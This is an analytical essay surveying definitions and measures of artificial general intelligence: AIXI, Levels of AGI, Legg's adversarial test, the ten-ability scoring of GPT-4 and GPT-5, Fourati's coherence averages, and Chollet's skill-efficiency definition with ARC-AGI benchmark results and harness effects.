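Exploration is a harder problem. AIXI tries something unfamiliar only if it expects the information to be worth the reward it gives up. Researchers once conjectured that it would eventually learn to behave optimally in every computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that bad initial weights can prevent this. Adding deliberate exploration helps. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true.

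Deliberate exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter note that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour on average over time has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful. Some mistakes are also permanent. For example, an agent may have to choose between two doors, one leading to lasting reward and the other to none, with no clue which is which and no way back. Any fixed first choice fails in one of the two possible worlds. Hutter found that no acting agent can have an error guarantee like Solomonoff's, because a single wrong action can ruin everything that follows, while a wrong prediction adds only one error.

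People also face choices they can't undo, so such choices don't show that machines can't be as intelligent as people. They do help explain why combining creativity with reliable reasoning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a failed attempt usually wastes only computing time. A planner that tried out treatments on patients could do lasting harm.

### What the theory requires of a language model

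The measure scores an agent on all the reward it receives while it learns. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that AIXI, a learning algorithm, should be compared with a language model's design and training method rather than with a finished model. AIXI keeps everything it discovers, but a finished model's weights are fixed and don't retain what it works out in a conversation.

This limits the support AIXI gives to premise 3. The theory shows that prediction and planning would be enough if the predictor learned from everything that happened to it and could predict what each action would cause. If good prediction includes lasting memory and continual learning, then language models lack part of what prediction requires, as well as planning. Otherwise, memory and continual learning have to be added to the list of requirements. Either way, adding reliable reasoning to today's models would not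 produce the system in the theorem.

The theorem also does not show how close to the ideal a system must come before it is useful, or as capable as a person. Genewein and colleagues see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to taking current methods well beyond human level, but they list continual learning, tasks involving very long texts and robust planning as present weaknesses. They leave open how far existing harnesses and reinforcement learning supply the planning that AIXI requires. They describe the theoretical arguments for the current approach as "neither complete nor conclusive".

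## AGI as matching the range of human mental abilities

Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence gives more intelligent systems higher scores, but it sets no threshold for general intelligence. Definitions that compare machines with people do set one, because people are the only uncontested example of general intelligence. Several of these definitions also list the abilities a system needs, so we can check premise 3, the idea that general intelligence needs little beyond fluent creativity and reliable reasoning, one ability at a time.

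### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed Levels of AGI, a scheme that rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The table gives their levels with some of their examples.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
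|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

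Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most mental tasks. They judged that the language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". In that sense Google DeepMind did call ChatGPT an AGI, but the researchers thought that Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, was closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI.

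Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the models of 2023 already were AGI because they could do so many kinds of things. Morris and colleagues replied that a model must also perform well, so one that can write code or do mathematics, but not with reliably correct results, falls short. This is nearly the same complaint as premise 2. If it were their only complaint, reliable reasoning would raise a model from Emerging AGI to Competent AGI, and the strong claim would hold under this definition.

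But they also require a system to perform what they call metacognitive tasks: learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and accurately judging what people think and know. They argue that learning is essential because no developer can prepare a system in advance for everything people will want from it. They don't require a body or consciousness, and a system can count as AGI even if a person directs its work, because they grade autonomy on a separate scale.

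The 50th percentile is also a higher bar than it sounds, because the comparison is only with adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Someone who writes better than half of them may be bad at accounting, and few people, if any, would reach the 50th percentile among accountants, translators and programmers at once. Competent AGI requires ordinary skill in each field, but more breadth than any one person has.

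Morris and colleagues left open which tasks belong on the list and how many of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven. Premise 3 depends heavily on that share. If 90% were enough, a system with no lasting memory might qualify, provided few of the tasks needed it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, credits the scheme with treating generality explicitly. It also points out that there is no agreed procedure for choosing the benchmarks or revising the levels, and that these decisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme.

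Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to dividing AI into narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they would instead use five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. This scale suits today's models better because it allows a model to be far more general than a chess program but less general than a person.

### Legg's search for a gap

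Legg gave Patel a simpler definition of his own in 2023, that an AGI is a machine that can do the sorts of mental things people can typically do. To test for it, he would first measure how well people do a wide range of tasks, then compare the machine's performance. No list could include everything people do, so he would then invite critics to look for things that people can clearly and typically do but the machine can't. If they tried hard and found nothing, he would conclude that the machine was probably AGI. Some gap might remain, but it would make no practical difference if nobody could find it with effort.

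One clear failure is enough to reject a system, so each success only removes one possible objection. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count for very little here, because no critic would start with number theory. A critic might ask the system to follow a film, or teach it on Monday how an office likes its reports and check on Friday whether it remembers. Premise 3 would hold only if every typical human task came down to having ideas and reasoning about them. In the same conversation, Legg named two abilities that don't: understanding streaming video and remembering particular events.

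Legg also explained why he thought memory would require a new design. A language model learns temporarily from the text it is reading and slowly, during training, from trillions of tokens. People also have something in between. The brain's hippocampus can store a stranger's name after one hearing. Legg thought that storing one fact quickly and extracting deep patterns over a lifetime were different problems, so it made sense for the brain to handle them separately. He saw no big obstacle to giving models something similar.

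The word "typically" keeps the test fair, because every individual person would fail a test that could include anything any human has ever done. By December 2025 Legg had split his definition in two. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, minimal AGI can handle the mental tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He would now let teams spend months searching a system for weak points. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

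The test's result depends on how hard the critics try, which is a weakness. A developer could also train away each failure the critics report. Legg's version partly guards against this because a system passes only when critics can no longer find new failures, and fixes that don't generalise would leave plenty to find.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities it tests come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test scores tend to correlate in people. Almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests now draw on this theory.

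Hendrycks and colleagues make each of the ten abilities worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. They specify tasks and give examples, and anyone can do the grading. For instance, a system that watched someone's holiday film last weekend should be able to describe what happened in it. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
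|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, inferring what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
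| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency of ideas, and not making facts up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The scores support the weak claim. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and reasoning contributed 7 of those points, more than any other ability. Mathematics, which depends on reasoning, contributed 6. Seeing and hearing together contributed another 10, so other abilities also moved the models toward AGI in this sense.

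The strong claim depends on how many points creativity and reliable reasoning could add to GPT-5's total. Fluent creativity is tested under retrieval, where fluency accounts for six of the ten points. One fluency task is to list as many uses of a pencil as possible, much like the Alternative Uses Task. GPT-5 scored 4 out of 6 for fluency and 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts. In reasoning, it lost two points on finding underlying rules and one on adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback.

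If a developer made GPT-5 perfect at both reasoning and retrieval, its reasoning score would rise from 7 to 10 and its retrieval score from 4 to 10, bringing its total from 57 to 66.

A supporter of the strong claim could fairly call this too strict, since reliable reasoning would help with other abilities. Adding the 2 points for visual reasoning and all 6 missing points for working memory brings the total to 74. The 26 points still missing are 10 for memory storage, 7 for speed, 4 each for vision and hearing, and 1 for general knowledge.

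Speed is the easiest of these abilities to dispute. Some of its tests measure reaction time or how fast a system can move a mouse. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Removing speed makes little difference. With the other nine abilities rescaled to total 100, GPT-5 scores 60, and perfect reasoning and retrieval would raise that to 70.

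Some of the points that GPT-5 lost on reasoning may reflect errors in visual perception. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) discusses Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Leading models did worse than most people when given the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when given descriptions of the same puzzles. In another case, an engineer enlarged some visual logic puzzles without changing their logic, and the models did much worse. This counts against premise 2, because better reasoning would not fix a failure to see the puzzle properly.

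These scores describe a model from 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project website in August 2026. The points lost for inventing facts are probably the most out of date, since some of Google's 2026 models rarely guess. In early 2026 Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guessed that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach the human level on every ability. He also thought a score of 100 would not be enough, since some abilities are hard to test.

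Adam Khoja, who co-wrote both the definition and the article on bottlenecks, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that later models had made him more confident in this forecast. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except continual learning, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models.

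### How far strengths can make up for weaknesses

Adding up points lets a brilliant mathematician with no memory score as well as someone who is fairly good at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90 points but none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of averages that punish unevenness. Write each ability as a number *s* from 0 to 1, where 1 is the human level. The average with exponent *p* is then

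M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further it approaches the weakest score. With two abilities, scored 1 and 0.25, the ordinary average would be 0.63, the geometric mean 0.5 and the harmonic mean 0.4.

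A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of the human level. GPT-5's geometric mean is then about 15%. (Fourati gives 16%, using scores that total 58.) Perfect reasoning and retrieval would raise the mean only to about 17%. Raising memory storage alone from 0 to 30% of the human level, a change Fourati also simulates, would raise the mean to about 54%.

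Much of this effect, which seems to count strongly against premise 3, comes from the floor. The table repeats the calculation with higher floors, which amounts to assuming that GPT-5 already had a little lasting memory that the tests missed.

| Assumed level of memory storage | GPT-5 | With perfect reasoning and retrieval | With memory storage at 30% instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 15% | 17% | 54% |
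| 1% | 39% | 44% | 54% |
| 10% | 49% | 55% | 54% |

Perfect reasoning and retrieval always multiply the score by about 1.14, but the gain from better memory depends on how bad memory was to begin with. If GPT-5 could store new information a tenth as well as a person, perfecting its reasoning and retrieval would raise its score slightly more than tripling its memory would. Fourati's rule therefore supports the conclusion that creativity and reasoning do little for a system if it has almost no lasting memory.

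Fourati prefers to average M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He supports this by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages from different tests aren't on the same scale, and a puzzle score can rise quickly without any change in lasting memory.

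He argues mainly that mental abilities depend on one another, and that the weakest part limits a complex system. This can't be right for every ability. A blind person with full marks in the other nine abilities would have a geometric mean of 25%, although nobody doubts that blind people have general intelligence. Memory storage may be harder to replace, because a person who could retain nothing new would struggle to learn a job or keep track of their own affairs. A sensible rule would treat some abilities as essential and let others compensate for each other, but someone has to decide which are essential.

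### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not calculating a total. Eight of the ten faculties they list are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

A creative language model that reasons reliably would have the abilities of reasoning and problem solving, and much of executive functions, which include planning and coming up with varied ideas. It would also have part of metacognition, the knowledge and control of one's own thinking, because a reliable reasoner notices when a step fails. Creativity and reliable reasoning don't cover perception, generation, attention, learning, memory or social cognition. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten abilities would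 fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

The proposed evaluation would test each faculty separately with varied, unpublished tasks, so that the answers could not have been in the training data, and an independent group would audit the results. A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these adults the system beats on each faculty. A system below the median on any faculty would have a significant weakness, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

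This is a stricter test of premise 3 than a points total, but nobody can run it yet. Burnell and colleagues drew their profiles for imaginary systems. They found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the strong claim leaves out most of these faculties. The many benchmarks for problem solving show how quickly models are improving at what they already do well.

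The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives some evidence on self-monitoring. It describes systems that are often confidently wrong, which suggests that they are poor at judging what they know. The report also gives another explanation, which is that training may reward confident claims, so a model might make them even when it could have recognised its uncertainty. If so, developers could correct part of the weakness by changing what they reward, without inventing a new ability.

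### Workarounds or legitimate parts

Many language model products remember their users' preferences, so a zero for memory may surprise people who use them every day. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this apparent memory a "capability contortion", meaning that a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. In their main example, developers put all of a project's files into a model's long context window, which holds the text it can take in at once, so that the model seems to remember the project. A model can also search the web instead of recalling a fact. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such workarounds brittle and expensive, and say that they fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

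*The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes how many steps a task takes, how much text a model can attend to, and whether information survives from one session to the next. A harness can help a model with a short context window complete a very long task by summarising along the way, while a model with a very large window may still remember nothing the next day. METR's rising time horizons are therefore evidence about long tasks, but provide little evidence about lasting memory.

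Defenders of the models have a good reply. Morris and colleagues argue that AGI should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it. On this view, an external memory that works is as good as a built-in one. Burnell and colleagues also think that researchers should evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. The human brain has specialised parts too. Companies often keep the workings of their systems secret, and the systems' parts may not be separable.

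They accept that this has awkward results. The same model becomes more intelligent when someone builds a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. They say that people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools. Morris and colleagues thought that whether those people should have tools might depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe, for instance, one should compare it with a person using modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative.

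If tools count, experiments can test whether they fill the gap, and the results so far are mixed. In *PRO-LONG* (2026), a simple harness kept a complete record of a model's experience, and the model wrote code to search it, work out the rules of a game and plan its moves. With this harness, the best model scored 97.4% on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. Two of the models came out after the benchmark, which may have helped them. The same approach scored only 25.7% on NetHack, a long and unforgiving dungeon game, though that was better than any earlier published run.

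This is the best evidence for premise 3 under a human-comparison definition. The model read the game boards with code instead of eyesight and used a program to remember, so a capable reasoner seems able to build substitutes for some of its missing abilities. If that worked everywhere, the list of ten abilities would shrink, and perhaps reasoning with a good enough harness would be most of what a system needed.

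Other harnesses have done worse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on long tasks with and without a scratchpad for notes. The scratchpad helped none of them and hurt six. The score of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Scores fell most for models that could use the notes but couldn't handle the extra work. None of the ten came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so stronger models might do better.

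Burnell and colleagues also list forgetting as an ability, since a system that keeps an old address along with the new one may use the wrong one. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tested agents on information that changed over time and found that they often relied on facts that were no longer true. Agents with a separate memory store remembered better than plain language models, but they became more brittle as the store grew and its contents changed more often. Both did badly at reasoning about what they remembered.

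Some learning may not fit into notes. An apprentice carpenter improves with practice in ways she couldn't write down, and she keeps those skills without rereading a manual. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real solution might be a small module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. People who think models already have enough raw intelligence sometimes reply that developers only have to add the right scaffolding. Todd doubts that scaffolding would close every gap. Even if it would, he says, building it is a large part of the challenge, and we don't have AGI until someone has done so.

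Legg's test could settle most of this dispute without anyone having to decide what counts as a contortion. The developer could use any harness, and the critics could spend weeks teaching the system a job. If the system's notes worked as well as a new employee's memory, the critics would find no gap.

### Hassabis's list for 2026

In January 2026, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that the missing parts included continual learning, better memory and better reasoning. A product can place a user's data in the context window, but he wanted the model itself to change over time, ideally, and said nobody had achieved that yet. In April he listed the missing parts as continuous learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The reliable reasoning in the strong claim covers reasoning and consistency, but not learning or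 memory.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a general system is one that can learn new knowledge in any domain. That makes it hard to treat continual learning as a minor addition to creativity and reliable reasoning. Levels of AGI, Legg's test and both lists of ten also include memory or learning in some form, so a supporter of the strong claim can't avoid the requirement by choosing another definition of this kind.

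His forecasts have still become more optimistic. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that by October he expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with agents, which suggests he thinks the missing parts are within reach.

Hassabis also sets a higher standard than the others. His AGI would have all of the brain's mental abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists, and he would add physical skill. It would have to produce a theory like general relativity, or a new genre of art as Picasso did. Solving any number of Erdős's problems would not be enough, because the system would also have to pose important conjectures of its own. When Kantrowitz suggested that this sounded more like superintelligence, Hassabis replied that individual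 people had done these things, though no single person has done all of them. A language model that met the strong claim's two conditions could produce many fitting ideas and reason from them without error, and still never come up with a question as good as Einstein's.

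## AGI as the ability to learn new skills efficiently

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a general system can learn new knowledge in any domain. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) defined intelligence by how little a system needs in order to learn new skills. He argued that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by writing their own knowledge into the program, as IBM's engineers did for Deep Blue, or by training it on vast amounts of data.

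Suppose a program stores millions of situations from a video game, each with a good response. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. Chollet points out that such a program could play any video game well if it stored enough situations, but it would have learned nothing that helped with a different kind of game.

His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the strategy game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can often use a new character well on the first try.

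Among people, skill is usually a sign of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. A machine may play well without being good at learning. The mathematical proofs that models produced in 2026 show great skill, but they are weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the models had trained on so much mathematics.

### The parts of the definition

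Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. His definition has four parts besides skill itself.

- Scope is the range of tasks on which one compares systems. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale because even human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, for example, but much worse at finding the longest one. He therefore compares machines with people on tasks that matter to people.
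- Prior knowledge is the share of a task's solution that the system has before it starts.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. A slow learner that needs to meet the same fact five times has to count it five times.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its prior knowledge or from whatever worked in practice. If the simplest method that works in practice also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.

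Leaving out some details, a system's score on one task is

value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Its intelligence is the average of these scores over the scope. Suppose three programs play an unfamiliar card game and all end up winning 60% of their hands against the same opponents. The table gives invented figures, with value times skill set to 1 for all three.

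| Program | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| An expert's rules, built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this definition, the quick learner is three times as intelligent as the slow one on this task, although they play equally well. The program with built-in rules shows no intelligence, because the expert did the learning.

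Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, they depend on the length of the shortest program. Chollet also thinks it impractical to measure everything a system already knows, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker raises a more basic objection, doubting that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though accepting that efficient learning is a sign of it. An old judge who learns slowly but decides wisely would score badly on Chollet's formula, yet most people would still call her intelligent. Chollet wanted a definition that would push researchers toward more flexible systems, and he never claimed it was the only true one.

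The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, built on this idea in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, the strong claim is true if fluent creativity and reliable reasoning are enough for a system to learn anything people can learn, with no more practice than people need.

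### Pattern matching and program search

Chollet's view of what efficient skill learning requires is close to the claim. He thinks general intelligence needs both intuitive pattern matching, which neural networks do well, and an explicit search over programs. In 2019 he sketched a system that would receive a few examples of a task, write many small programs that might explain them, and discard those that got the examples wrong. It would then choose among the remaining programs, perhaps using judgement learned from earlier tasks. This is much like the generate-and-check loop that produced proofs in Lean, except that the programs are checked against the examples.

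But a few examples are a weak check on a program. If the red shape moves left in all three examples and is also always the largest, then "move the red shape" and "move the largest shape" both pass. The two programs give different answers when the largest shape is blue. Chollet doesn't expect the simplest program that passes to be the right one in general, so the system needs good judgement about which rules are plausible. In his sketch, the system also reuses pieces of programs that worked on earlier tasks, so it has to keep what it learns.

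There is some evidence that combining program search with a neural network helps. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program searcher with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, for $0.000035 per task. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. ARC Prize gives the neural system's score alone as 24%, at $0.20 per task. The scores are only loosely comparable because they come from different sets of tasks.

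Language models have since scored far higher on these puzzles without a separate search program. But a reasoning model can search within its written reasoning, by proposing a rule, testing it on the examples and trying another, so the higher scores don't show that Chollet was wrong about search.

### Puzzles with an unstated rule

Chollet published the first version of his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In one task, a diagonal line continues across the grid and bounces off a red obstacle. The solver then gets a new starting grid and has three attempts to produce the finished grid exactly. The tasks involve no language and little knowledge beyond what Chollet believes people have from birth or soon after, namely objects, counting, simple geometry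 and the idea of a goal.

According to the foundation, language models without step-by-step reasoning did badly on these puzzles however large they became, and the latest such models were still doing badly in March 2026. OpenAI's o1 and o3 made the first real progress. This is good evidence for the weak claim under Chollet's definition, since adding reasoning let models solve unfamiliar puzzles that larger models without it could not.

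ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with more steps. People take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%.

The foundation believes that some of this rise came from preparation for the test. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After enough of this training, the model has less to work out when given a new puzzle. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of numbers, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, though nobody had mentioned the test or its colours. Its training data therefore probably included many ARC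 puzzles, whether or not Google intended this.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and either presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting, choose a goal and plan how to reach it. Every game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

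Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. *VISTA* (2026) gives the rule for a completed level as

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the median number among people who completed the level on their first play. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and one that never finishes gets nothing. Squaring the ratio makes trial and error expensive. Thinking costs nothing, because only actions in the game count.

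Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, level 1 counts for 1/15 of the score and level 5 for 5/15. Suppose an AI matches the median person on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. Its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0) / 15, or about 32%, although it finished four of the five levels. A cap also prevents unusually fast play on some levels from making up for levels the AI never finished.

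The table shows how quickly scores rose in 2026. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarises long histories.

| Model | Month | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
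| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |

The standard-harness figures for the two November models come from posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. ARC Prize's results page appears to list each model's best score, so Fable's 97.7% is probably from an adapted harness.

Some early failures may have had little to do with learning. For *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close as they could. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The text versions were not exact copies, and the public games are easier than the private ones used for official scores. Still, the result suggests that the model had trouble with space and vision as well as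 with discovering rules. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) similarly attributes ARC-AGI-3 results to perception and not planning. The foundation disagrees because a specially built harness let a model solve some games from the same grids.

### What a harness adds

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the most important flaw in the standard setup, which is that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

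The tests of GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six settings of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, and from 96.7%, at the setting called "none", to 99.9% in the adapted harness, which keeps the model's earlier work. Keeping that work therefore helped Astra more than reasoning harder about each move did. This counts against premise 2, since much of what had looked like weak reasoning was a failure to remember.

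The foundation had a good reason to be strict about harnesses. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built with a few public games in mind. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had supplied some of the intelligence themselves, which is what Chollet means by buying skill.

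The adapted harness is different because it contains no strategy for the games. People remember their earlier reasoning as they play, so deleting a model's reasoning makes the comparison with them less fair. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that Astra's top score relied on software unavailable to OpenAI's rivals. That objection has weakened since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.1% in November and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored nearly as high. The standard harness still gives the better comparison between companies' models, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

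Astra's notes also resembled the kind of program search that Chollet had in mind. Astra invented a compact notation for the state of each game, the rules it had discovered and the moves it planned. In the PRO-LONG harness, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) felt vindicated but said the key question was how robust the ability would be outside such tests.

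### Do the scores meet the definition?

With the adapted harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The number of actions taken in an unfamiliar game is a reasonable measure of experience, so Astra learned from less experience than people did in these games.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but it tried each game on ten people and kept it if at least two finished. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The median number of actions also comes only from people who completed a level. Astra was therefore compared with the more successful players, which makes its result more impressive.

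Prior knowledge is a harder problem. The scoring rule counts the experience a player gains during the game but not what the player already knew. In Chollet's formula, a person with a prior knowledge of 0.2, an experience of 0.6 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 scores about 0.63. A model that needs half the experience, and so fewer actions, scores only 0.11 if its training has already supplied 0.6 of the solution and left a difficulty of 0.1. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

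The foundation tried to limit preparation by publishing only 25 games and making the 110 private ones different and harder. A company could still create thousands of similar games and train on them, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did this. High scores on earlier versions of the test did not always carry over to later ones. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that had learned to find unstated rules in general should have done better on the games, though a poor harness may also have lowered its score.

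Astra's learning was also expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses. The cost doesn't lower Astra's score on Chollet's formula, which counts information and not computing. Chollet suggested in 2019 that researchers might also want to measure efficiency in computing or energy, and a person would easily beat Astra on either.

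The games cover only a small part of what people can learn. The foundation designed each game so that people could solve it within about 20 minutes, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. People can also learn Portuguese, plumbing or how a particular company works, which takes months or years. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, while a plumber deals with old houses and vague complaints. Recent models have failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees, which is some evidence that this difference matters.

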